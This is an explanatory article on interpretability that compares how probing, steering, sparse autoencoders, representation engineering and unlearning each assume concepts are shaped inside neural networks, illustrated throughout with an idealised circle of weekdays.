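# The shape of concepts in neural networks and why interpretability methods disagree

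## What is inside a network, and what shapes could a concept take there?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Much of it concerns concepts, meaning properties of the input or output that people can name, such as the sentiment of a film review, the profession of the person in a biography, or the day of the week. Researchers train small classifiers to detect a concept from a network's internal numbers (probing) and alter those numbers to make the concept stronger or weaker in the output (steering). They also try to delete concepts (concept erasure and unlearning) and compile large catalogues of the concepts a network seems to hold, usually with sparse autoencoders. These methods all treat concepts as mathematical objects, but not all as the same kind. Their results sometimes differ too, and researchers may remove a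 concept by one method's standard and then find it again with another method.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called the token's embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

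An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds at one layer and one position while it processes one input. The model's designers fix the length of the list. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) gives a length of 4096 for Meta's Llama models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a range from hundreds for small models to tens of thousands for large ones.

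Elhage and colleagues also gave the name "residual stream" to the running vector at each token position. A layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the activation at any depth is a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 is the embedding and Attn_k and MLP_k are the outputs of the two blocks in layer k. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which for a given input mostly amounts to rescaling.) Whatever a layer adds stays in the total until a later layer adds something that cancels it. That makes the residual stream a natural place to look for concepts, since one vector holds the sum of everything the earlier layers have contributed at that position.

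A list of 4096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4096 dimensions. Distances, angles and straight lines there follow the same formulas as in two dimensions, with more terms in the sums. One prompt gives one point for each layer and position. Researchers often record just the last position of the prompt, because in these models only that position can use information from the whole prompt. A thousand prompts then give a cloud of a thousand points at each layer, and researchers look for the concept "Tuesday" in that cloud.

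The simplest shape a concept could take is a single coordinate, such as a number that goes up when the text is about Tuesday. There is little reason to expect this in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that interacts with it, and get a model that behaves identically. There is more reason to expect it inside the MLP blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, but single neurons there often respond to several unrelated concepts.

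A concept can't be a single point either. The word "Tuesday" produces a different point in each sentence, because its activation also carries information from the rest of the sentence. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) take the general argument from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who observed in 1987 that a situation is unlikely to recur in exactly the same form. Anything that generalises must therefore treat a range of points as the same concept. That leaves two possibilities, that a concept is a set of points or that it is a regular pattern in how the points shift as the concept changes.

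### Two values, many values, a continuum

The range of shapes a concept could take depends on how many values it has. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) also specifies which values are near which others, making the concept a topological space.

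A binary concept has two values, such as whether a model refuses a request or complies, or whether a verb is in the past or present tense. Other concepts have many separate values, such as kinds of animal or the 28 professions in a dataset of short biographies that Naowarat and colleagues use. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) calls these multinomial. Some of them are ordered. Ages and letters form a sequence, and weekdays and months form a cycle, while professions have no natural order. Continuous concepts have values that vary without gaps. The release date of a song varies along a line, and a place on a map varies over a plane.

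Whether a concept is binary, many-valued or continuous is partly the researcher's choice. "Weekend or not" is binary, "day of the week" has seven values and "time of the week" is continuous, though all three describe the same stretch of time. Two values allow little more than two clusters and the line between their centres. With seven, the clusters could form a row, a ring, a scatter with every day equally far from every other, or no pattern. Appapogu and colleagues observe that multinomial concepts in general have far more candidate geometries than binary ones, and that nobody knows in advance how many dimensions a given concept takes up.

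### Seven days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, reported that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. An idealised version of that circle is a convenient test case, because it is small enough to work out by hand. Put the seven days at equal steps around a circle of radius 1 in a plane, with day k at the point

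p_k = (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7).

| Day | k | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Tuesday | 1 | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 2 | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 3 | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 4 | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 5 | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 6 | (0.62, −0.78) |

The weekend days are k = 5 and k = 6. Monday is as close to Sunday as to Tuesday, and the average of all seven points is the centre of the circle.

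The plane is only a small part of a real activation space, which has thousands of other dimensions that carry information about the rest of the sentence. The usual assumption, which Modell calls superposition, is that these parts add: x = φ(z) + η, where φ(z) depends only on the value z of the concept and η depends on everything else. In the example, φ puts each day at its place on the circle, and η shifts the activation for reasons unrelated to the day.

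### Region, direction, subspace, manifold

A region is a set of points, written R = {x : g(x) > 0}, where the function g is positive inside the set and nowhere else. A partition divides the whole space into regions that do not overlap. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a human concept as a measurable set of points and describes each neuron of a sparse autoencoder by the region where its output is positive. If every point of the plane is assigned to the nearest day, the plane divides into seven wedges of about 51 degrees, and the weekend is two neighbouring wedges. In the full space, each wedge extends without limit through the thousands of other dimensions, because in the idealised picture those dimensions have no bearing on the day.

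A region can have any shape, so researchers often add requirements. Tětková and colleagues study one of these, convexity. A region R is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, that is, if tx + (1 − t)y belongs to R whenever x and y do and t lies between 0 and 1. The weekend is convex, but the five working days together are not, because the straight line from Monday to Friday cuts through Saturday's wedge.

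A direction is a unit vector v, an arrow of length 1. The strength of the concept in an activation x is the dot product v·x, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. Adding αv to the activation raises that strength by α, so the same vector can be used to measure the concept and to change it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the classic example from word embeddings, where the vector for "queen" is roughly the vector for "king" plus a fixed vector from male to female. The linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that networks represent concepts as directions.

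In the seven-day picture, v = (0.22, −0.97) is a good direction for the weekend. It points midway between Saturday and Sunday, directly away from Wednesday. Saturday and Sunday both score 0.90 on it, Monday and Friday 0.22, Tuesday and Thursday −0.62, and Wednesday −1. A threshold of 0.5 therefore separates the weekend from the weekdays without error. The scores are less useful for identifying the day of the week, because Monday ties with Friday and Tuesday with Thursday.

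With several directions at once, the object is a subspace. Appapogu and colleagues write the general form as

A = {Lq + b : q ∈ ℝ^k}.

The columns of L are k unit vectors at right angles to one another, q is a list of k coordinates along them, and b is the offset, or centre. If b is zero, the result is a linear subspace, which passes through the origin. In general it is an affine subspace, which need not pass through the origin. For the days of the week, k is 2, the columns of L are the two axes of the plane, q is the pair of numbers in the table, and b is the mean activation over the seven days. On paper b is zero because the drawing has its origin at the centre of the circle. There is no reason to expect b to be zero in a model, because prompts about weekdays have much in common besides the day, and all of it goes into b.

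The plane also contains a great many points that are no day at all, including the centre of the circle and everything far outside it. A manifold leaves these out. It is the set of points that a smooth map s produces from a few coordinates,

M = {s(u) : u ∈ U},

where U is the set of permitted coordinates. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, who also use the weekdays as their running example, describe the loop of days with a map of this kind. Here one coordinate is enough: s(t) = (cos 2πt/7, sin 2πt/7), with t running from 0 to 7. Whole numbers give the days, t = 1.5 lies halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, and at t = 7 the curve is back at Monday. Distance changes its meaning as well. From Monday to Thursday is 2.69 along the circle but 1.95 in a straight line, and the straight line runs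 through the interior, where there are no days.

### How the shapes contain one another

The four shapes overlap. A direction v with a threshold c divides the space into two regions, the points where v·x > c and the rest. Several such cuts can enclose a convex region with flat sides, and enough cuts, possibly infinitely many, can form any closed convex region. A direction is also a subspace with k = 1 and b = 0.

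A curved manifold always lies inside some flat subspace. One coordinate is enough to describe a position on a circle, but the circle itself occupies a two-dimensional subspace. Other curves need more room, and Modell stresses that a manifold may bend and twist through many more dimensions than the concept itself has. Because everything lies inside the full space, finding a subspace that contains the manifold is informative only when the subspace is small. This containment also explains some confusion over the word "linear". Engels and colleagues call their circles linear because they sit in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear because this subspace has more than one dimension, so two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the days of the week are "linearly represented".

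Lines, planes and curves are all sets of points, so the region is the most general of the four shapes. But saying only that a concept is a region rules out almost nothing. Lines and curves, by contrast, have no thickness, so a noisy activation will almost never land exactly on one, and researchers instead measure how close it comes. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) combine shapes in *From Directions to Regions*, dividing activation space into regions and giving each its own centre and small subspace.

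Choosing a shape does not determine which object of that shape is the right one. Naowarat and colleagues note that, by the bare definition, any subspace could count as a concept's subspace. Appapogu and colleagues require the object to be complete, meaning that everything about the concept can be recovered from it, and exclusive, meaning that nothing else can. Barez and colleagues require it to predict the concept and to have a causal effect on what the model does. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation has no definite meaning unless it specifies the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data.

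This matters for safety because researchers hope to check and control AI models through their activations, such as by monitoring for deception or deleting knowledge of how to make a bomb. Whether someone has found, changed or removed a concept depends on what object they take the concept to be. For example, deleting the weekend direction from the seven-day picture collapses the circle onto a line, but the seven days still sit at seven different points.

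## What does each method assume about the shape of a concept?

Researchers usually choose a method rather than a shape, and the method's formula determines whether the result can be a region, a direction, a subspace or a manifold. Lee and colleagues sorted papers by how they use the linear representation hypothesis and found that a large share assume it without testing it, to justify using linear probes, sparse autoencoders or steering vectors. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that such papers do not share one hypothesis, because the tools rest on different mathematical objects. In the formulas below, h is the activation that a method reads or changes.

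### Probing

A linear probe computes the score

s(h) = w·h + b

and reports the concept when the score is positive. Here w is a list of weights and b is a single number that sets the threshold. Like any direction with a threshold, they divide the space in two along a flat boundary, and each side is called a half-space. A linear probe therefore assumes that activations with the concept lie on one side and the others on the opposite side.

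That assumption is weak, because the two clouds of points can be curved or in several pieces as long as a flat boundary fits between them. On the circle formed by the days of the week, a linear probe can pick out any run of neighbouring days, not just the weekend. It can't pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday together, because no straight line separates those three days from the other four.

There are several ways to fit the weights to labelled examples. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) compares logistic regression with two simpler formulas. The difference of means sets w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation with the concept and μ₀ the average without it. Linear discriminant analysis sets w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where the matrix Σ measures how activations vary around those averages, so directions with a lot of unrelated variation count for less.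 All three methods produce a half-space, but the tilt of its boundary can differ considerably between them. Each token has its own activation, so probing a long text also requires choosing how to combine tokens. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages the score over all tokens, while attention probes learn how much weight to give each token.

Probes can also be nonlinear classifiers. The main probe in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* is a small network with hidden layers of 256, 64 and 32 units. Its boundary can bend, so it can mark out a region of almost any shape and could easily separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. The usual objection is that a powerful probe may compute the answer itself from other information in the activation, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence of what the model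 had already computed. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes for this reason. In its preliminary experiments, nonlinear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions. Researchers who reason this way can choose a linear probe without assuming that the model represents the concept linearly.

A probe succeeds if it predicts the concept on examples it has not seen. Researchers report its accuracy or its AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores above a random example without it. A poor score is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified stones as black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time, which looked like evidence for a nonlinear representation. The researchers then redefined the concept as whether a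 stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, and linear probes reached 99%.

### Steering

Steering in its basic form adds a fixed vector while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv.

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering software EasySteer, describe α as setting both strength and direction, with positive values enhancing the concept and negative values suppressing it. A common method, contrastive activation addition, sets v to the mean difference μ₁ − μ₀. The difference-of-means probe uses the same formula for w, but doubling both w and b leaves every classification unchanged, while doubling v doubles the size of the change that steering makes.

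The formula treats a concept as a displacement, a step of fixed length and direction that means the same thing wherever it starts. This assumption fails on the weekday circle, where "one day later" is a different displacement for each day. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is well outside the circle and still closer to Thursday than to any other day.

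Users judge steering by the output text. According to *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026), the benchmark AxBench scores a response for the presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency, then takes the harmonic mean, which is low whenever one of the three is low. Equal displacements can have unequal effects on the output because the later layers are nonlinear. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) examined this with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering effects varied between inputs, and on some inputs the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose individual pairs of examples differed in similar directions, and for those whose two groups of examples lay further apart along v. We would expect this if steering works to the extent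 that a single displacement describes the concept. Braun concludes that a constant vector is often too simple, although the correlations do not show which shape would be better.

Some steering methods rotate activations instead. They pick a plane with perpendicular unit vectors e₁ and e₂, take the part of the activation that lies in it, h_P, and turn that part to a chosen angle θ:

h′ = h − h_P + |h_P| (cos θ e₁ + sin θ e₂).

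*Angular Steering* (2025) presents vector addition and the deletion of a direction as special cases of rotation in a plane, and *Selective Steering* (2026) builds on the same framework. The rotation gives every activation the same angle in the plane and leaves its length unchanged. It therefore assumes that the concept lies in the angle and that length carries something else. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) points out that in vector addition, by contrast, changing α alters both the activation's alignment with v and its length, so the same vector turns a short activation much further than a long one.

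*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) derives steering by vector addition and steering by rotation from the same rule, moving the activation in the direction that most increases log p₊(h) − log p₋(h). Here p₊ and p₋ are the densities of activations with and without the desired property. If both are round Gaussian clouds of equal spread, that direction is the difference between their means, μ₁ − μ₀, at every point, so the rule becomes vector addition. If the activations lie on a sphere, with the desired ones gathered around one direction and the others spread evenly, the rule gives a rotation towards that direction. Each formula is therefore right under a different assumption about how activations are distributed.

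Other methods let the change depend on the input. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies selected coordinates by a factor instead of adding a constant, so large values change more than small ones and no value changes sign. Wurgaft and colleagues move activations along a fitted curve. Jafari and colleagues write the general case as h + α(x, c) d(x, c), where both the strength α and the direction d depend on the input x and the concept c. If d is flexible enough, this formula can describe almost any change, so good results are weak evidence about the shape of the concept.

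### Dictionary learning

Probing and steering start from a concept that the researcher has chosen. Dictionary learning starts from a large collection of activations and looks for vectors that can rebuild all of them:

h ≈ m + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_n d_n.

The vector m is a constant, and the vectors d_i, called atoms, make up the dictionary. The coefficients c_i change from one activation to the next, and most of them are zero. A sparse autoencoder learns the atoms together with an encoder that computes the coefficients. In the standard version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. People then look at the texts on which an atom is active and try to name the concept.

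The formula assumes that an activation is a sum of separate contributions, and that an atom contributes the same vector whatever else is active. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also requires the coefficients to be non-negative, so an atom represents a ray that runs one way from m, with the concept growing stronger along it. "Direction" here is therefore narrower than a line with two ends, such as one from past tense to present tense.

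A good reconstruction alone does not show that the atoms are the right ones. Yao and colleagues note that replacing the atoms with mixtures of themselves and adjusting the coefficients to match can give exactly the same reconstruction. The sparsity penalty, which favors few active atoms, rules out nearly all such mixtures, so the individual atoms depend on that penalty as well as on the model's activations.

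For the weekdays, this preference favours a dictionary of seven atoms over one of four. Seven atoms of length 1, one for each day, rebuild the circle exactly with one active atom at a time. Four atoms, pointing both ways along the two axes, rebuild it equally well but need two active atoms for every day except Monday. The coefficients always add up to 1 with seven atoms and to as much as 1.4 with four, so the penalty is lower with seven. The catalogue then lists seven separate concepts, and the order of the days remains only in the angles between the atoms.

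Users hope for low reconstruction error, few active atoms and atoms that people can interpret. Examples in the survey by Lee and colleagues include an atom for words beginning with "w" in the small model Pythia-70M and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Raising the bridge atom's coefficient made Claude write about the bridge, which is steering with an atom instead of the mean difference.

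### Representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, combine detecting and changing a concept in a single programme. To find a concept such as truthfulness, they show the model a series of texts, ask it how much of the concept each one contains, and record the activation at the last token. They pair up the activations, subtract one from the other in each pair, and compute the first principal component of the differences, which is the line along which the differences vary most. They call this component the reading vector, v, and score a new activation h by computing v·h. Typically, 5 to 128 texts are enough. The texts need no labels, although a few labelled examples help to decide which direction along the line indicates more of the concept and which layer to use.

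For the control step, they give three operations that can use the same vector:

- Linear combination: h′ = h ± v
- Piecewise: h′ = h + sign(v·h) v
- Projection: h′ = h − (v·h / |v|²) v

The three operations use different properties of v. Linear combination is additive steering, so both the length and the sign of v matter. The piecewise operation divides the space into two half-spaces and pushes each activation further into its own, so the length matters but the sign doesn't. Projection deletes the component along v, so neither matters. Yao and colleagues find this kind of shift in the work of Arditi and colleagues on refusal. Arditi and colleagues added a mean-difference vector at its full length in one experiment and removed the component along it in another. Both interventions worked, and they reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. But the first result concerns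 a displacement and the second a line, so they don't support quite the same claim.

Using one vector for both probing and steering assumes that the direction along which a concept is easiest to read is also the direction along which the model responds to it. Yao and colleagues explain why this assumption needs an argument. Suppose we multiply the second of two coordinates by ten. A displacement of (1, 1) becomes (1, 10), but probe weights of (1, 1) must become (1, 0.1) to give the same scores. The two vectors were identical and now point in very different directions, although the data and the concept are the same. Comparing a probe with a steering vector therefore requires choosing how to measure lengths and angles in activation space.

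Zou and colleagues warn that what works for reading a concept may not work for controlling it. They list four kinds of evidence: the score should predict the concept, changing the activation along v should change behaviour, removing v should impair that behaviour, and putting v back should restore it. Much of their evidence is of the first two kinds. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the answer with the best truthfulness score was right 57 to 61% of the time, averaged over three sizes of Llama 2 chat models. The answer to which the models assigned the highest probability was right 32% of the time. In a separate experiment, changing activations to make a model more honest raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points.

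Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers and replaced the reading vector with a broader term, "concept operator", which can be a vector or another object and can be used to change weights instead of activations. They note that any choice of operator involves assumptions about the concept's geometry. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, still base the field on the linear representation hypothesis, and expect that if it is false, editing one attribute could alter others unpredictably.

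### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to make a model lose some knowledge or ability, represented by a "forget set" of texts, while keeping everything else, represented by a "retain set". A common test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, where guessing scores 25%. Researchers want this score to fall while the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, stays the same, and quite different operations can achieve this.

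Some of them delete a subspace. For activations, the operation is

h′ = h − VVᵀh,

where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. With one column, this is the projection of Zou and colleagues. It assumes that everything about the concept lies in one flat subspace through the origin and that the model can do without the rest of what lies there.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *QR-Erase*, delete a subspace of the weights instead. If W is the weight matrix of a layer, T is the change in W that goes with learning the forget set, and P is the projection onto the subspace that matters for the retain set, their edit amounts to

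W′ = W − (I − P)T,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by I − P spares whatever the two sets share. An earlier method, UNLEARN, subtracts a weighted mixture of T and its separated version, as *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes, and so can delete some of the shared part too. When T has low rank, the output of the edited layer changes only within a small subspace, by an amount that depends on the input. The assumption is about what the model learned during training, and it does not require activations about the topic to form any particular shape. In one test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Lizzo and Heck cut accuracy in arithmetic from 99.5% to 20.3% by editing only the layers where T was largest, and accuracy on a related mathematics benchmark fell by just 2.4 points.

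Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) does not look for a subspace at all. It retrains the model so that the activations h₁, …, h_m on the forget set approach a fixed target cu, where u is a random unit vector and c sets the length. A second term in the loss keeps activations on the retain set close to their old values. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes the result as random hidden states, but the target is random only in that someone drew it at random once. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split the forget term into two parts, up to a constant factor:

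|h̄ − cu|² + (1/m) Σ |h_j − h̄|²,

where h̄ is the mean of the forget activations. The first part moves the mean to the target, and the second squeezes all the activations into a single point.

RMU's loss doesn't assume a shape for the hazardous knowledge. Only the choice of texts specifies the concept. However, the layers RMU retrains must be able to distinguish forget texts from retain texts, because RMU has to move the activations of the first group and leave those of the second alone. The closest thing to an assumed shape is therefore a region, which can have any form those layers can learn to separate.

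Variants of RMU change the target. One in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) adds a random vector to each original activation, which is additive steering trained into the weights. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a truthfulness vector taken from the weights of a linear probe. In Zephyr-7B, the truthfulness vector lowered WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 28.2% and a random vector lowered it to 25.6%, while MMLU dropped by a few points in both cases. The truthfulness vector also improved the model's answers on TruthfulQA. Projecting out that vector instead of adding it lowered WMDP accuracy to 32.9%, though truthfulness has no special connection to biology or hacking. A model can therefore fail a test of hazardous knowledge even if no one has located that knowledge in the model.

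Shkabrii and colleagues' method, PINT, uses no target. It trains the model until the activations on the forget set are as close as possible to statistically independent of the tokens that come next. Suppose a model should forget that a man's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. If RMU fully succeeds, later layers receive the same activation for a question about either parent's job, so the model must answer both questions alike. PINT allows the activations to differ, so the model could answer "actor" for the father and "literature professor" for the mother. PINT's measure of dependence also detects nonlinear relationships, so the method does not assume that a concept is a direction or a subspace.

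Unlearning also overlaps with the other methods. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) unlearns through input-dependent steering, without changing the weights. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* unlearns by fixing the coefficients of selected atoms. The table gives separate rows to methods that share a name but make different assumptions.

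| Method | Object | Assumed shape | Sign of success | Observation that would contradict the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Weights w and threshold b | Half-space | Correct predictions on new examples | A curved boundary separates new examples well, and no flat one does |
| Nonlinear probing | Classifier | Region of almost any shape | Correct predictions on new examples | Hardly any, since the boundary can bend to fit |
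| Additive steering | Displacement v | The same step everywhere | The concept appears in fluent, relevant output | The same vector strengthens the concept on some inputs and weakens it on others |
| Steering by rotation | Plane and angle | Angle within a plane | The concept appears in fluent, relevant output | Activations with equal angles but different lengths express the concept to different degrees |
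| Input-dependent steering | Function of the input | None in the general case | The concept appears in fluent, relevant output | Hardly any, since the function can adapt to each input |
| Dictionary learning | Dictionary of atoms | Sum of a few rays | Accurate reconstruction from few atoms that people can interpret | The concept stays in the reconstruction error, or shows only in the joint pattern of several atoms |
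| Representation engineering with a reading vector | Reading vector v | One line for reading and changing | The score predicts the concept, and moving along v changes behaviour | The score predicts the concept, but moving along v changes nothing |
| Unlearning by subspace removal | Subspace of activations or weights | Flat subspace, separable from other knowledge | Failure on the forget set, unchanged results elsewhere | The knowledge survives outside the subspace, or unrelated abilities disappear with it |
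| Unlearning by misdirection (RMU) | Retrained weights and a target vector | Region that holds the forget texts, of any form | Failure on the forget set, unchanged results elsewhere | No retraining moves the forget texts without also moving the retain texts |

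## What do the four shapes predict about one another?

If a concept is a direction, that should be detectable with every method, including those that don't assume it. The other shapes also have consequences, which we can work out on paper by supposing that a concept has a given shape and applying each method to it.

As before, write an activation as h = φ(z) + η, where z is the concept's value and η is everything else, which we now assume is independent of z. Probes depend only on the activations, but the effect of steering also depends on what the model does with them, so each case needs a statement about both:

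- Direction: φ(z) = zv, where v has length 1, and the model responds to the amount z.
- Subspace: the values of φ fill k ≥ 2 flat dimensions, as places on a map would, and the model responds to the whole position.
- Manifold: the values of φ lie along a curve, such as the circle of weekdays, and the model responds to the position along it.
- Region: the model responds only to whether h lies inside some set R.

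| True shape | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Steering with one vector | Removing one direction | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Succeeds | Succeeds, usually with little gain | Same gradual effect from every starting point | No probe finds the concept afterwards | One atom for each end of the line |
| Subspace | Reads one coordinate; k probes read them all | Succeeds | Same effect from every starting point, but only one kind of change | The other coordinates remain | A small group of atoms, several active at once |
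| Manifold | Reads any stretch that a flat cut separates | Succeeds | Works near one point, fails or reverses elsewhere | Flattens the curve, but most values stay distinct | Many atoms, each active on a short stretch |
| Region | Succeeds only if a flat boundary fits | Succeeds | No effect at first, then a sudden change at the boundary | Linear probes fail, nonlinear ones may succeed | No fixed pattern |

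Nonlinear probes succeed in every row if they have enough examples, so their success is no evidence for any particular shape.

### If the concept is a direction

Adding αv to an activation raises z by α, wherever the activation starts. Deleting the component along v turns zv + η into η − (v·η)v, which no longer contains z, so even a nonlinear probe can't recover it. A sparse autoencoder needs just one atom if the concept is either off or on. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models the training loss for such a concept as 1 without an atom and λ with one, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. Adding more atoms doesn't lower the loss further.

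A linear probe succeeds too, but its weights need not equal v. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with the concepts "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). A probe that scores 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy" must have weights (1, −1). Steering with those weights would also change "happy", because (1, −1) is two units of "cat" minus one unit of "happy". Deleting the activation's component along (1, −1) fails as well, because it turns the (1, 0) of "cat" into (0.5, 0.5), which is half a unit of "happy".

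Linear probes can also fail when a model stores many directions in few dimensions. Garg and colleagues suppose that at most k of m concepts are active at once. A suitable nonlinear method can then recover all of them from a number of dimensions on the order of k log(m/k), but linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). The number of dimensions needed therefore grows roughly with k² for linear probes, but only roughly in proportion to k for the nonlinear method. So if a nonlinear probe beats a linear one, the concept may be curved, or it may be a direction that other concepts interfere with.

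### If the concept fills a subspace or follows a curve

On a map, one linear probe can read how far north a place is and another how far east. Moving a hundred kilometres north is the same displacement everywhere, so adding a single vector makes that change reliably, though it can't move anything east. Deleting the north–south direction leaves the east–west position intact. A sparse autoencoder's coefficients can't be negative, so covering the plane takes at least three atoms, and most places need two of them at once.

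The weekday circle also lies in a plane, and two linear probes can locate a day on it just as well. Linear probing therefore doesn't distinguish a circle from a filled plane, but steering does. Adding the step from Monday to Tuesday, (−0.38, 0.78), to Friday gives (−1.28, 0.35), and the nearest day to that point is Thursday. The same vector moves Sunday, Monday and Tuesday a day forward and Friday and Saturday a day back, while Wednesday and Thursday stay closest to their original days. A curve is therefore one possible cause of the reversed effects that Braun observed.

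Atoms also behave differently on a curve. If n atoms point at evenly spaced places on a circle and only one is active at a time, the largest squared error is sin²(π/n), which is 0.50 for 4 atoms, 0.15 for 8 and 0.02 for 24. Each added atom reduces this error. Michaud and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as more atoms, up to dozens, divided the circle into shorter arcs. When the points' distance from the centre also varied, the autoencoders no longer divided up the shape and the loss levelled off early, which is closer to the prediction for a subspace.

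In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) use "tiling" for the division into arcs and "capture" for the use of one small group of atoms for the whole shape. They treat a direction as the special case in which the manifold is a single ray. They find that sparse autoencoders mix the two in practice, so a real dictionary may not match either row of the table exactly.

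### If the concept is a region

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) builds regions from directions. Each attribute of a bird, such as having feathers or laying eggs, has a direction and a threshold, and "bird" is the region where an activation passes all the thresholds. A linear probe could detect each attribute, but a single linear probe for "bird" could only approximate the region. Because the region widens without limit, adding a long enough vector that points into it will bring any activation inside. If the region were bounded, such as a ball around the average bird, lengthening the same vector would eventually carry the activation out the other side.

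If concepts are regions, steering should also change the output in steps, with no change while the activation stays inside one region and a quick change at the boundary. On a continuous manifold, equal movements should have more even effects. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this by moving activations around the weekday loop of Llama-3.1-8B at constant speed. When they intervened at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as the region picture predicts. When they intervened at layer 28, it changed more smoothly, so the result can depend on the layer.

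Sparse autoencoders could represent a region in more than one way because they are trained to reconstruct positions, and their loss has no term for boundaries. If the activations cluster around the region's centre, one atom may point at the cluster. For Xiong's birds, the autoencoder would instead learn one atom per attribute, and "bird" would appear only in the joint pattern of those atoms. The result also depends on the autoencoder's design, since according to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), some types rely on concepts being separable by a flat boundary, while TopK autoencoders rely on them differing in angle.

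### Why two-valued concepts hide their shape

The removal test is less informative than it looks for concepts with just two values, which many experiments use. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. With two classes, the averages differ along a single line, so deleting that line is enough to prevent any linear probe from beating a constant guess, whatever the concept's shape.

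In the seven-day picture, the line between the average weekend day and the average working day is the weekend direction, (0.22, −0.97). Deleting it leaves one coordinate:

| Friday | Thursday | Saturday | Wednesday | Sunday | Tuesday | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.97 | −0.78 | −0.43 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The weekend and the working days now both average zero, so a linear probe for the weekend fails. A nonlinear probe that tests for values near −0.43 or 0.43 is right every time. If the weekend were a direction, the nonlinear probe would fail too.

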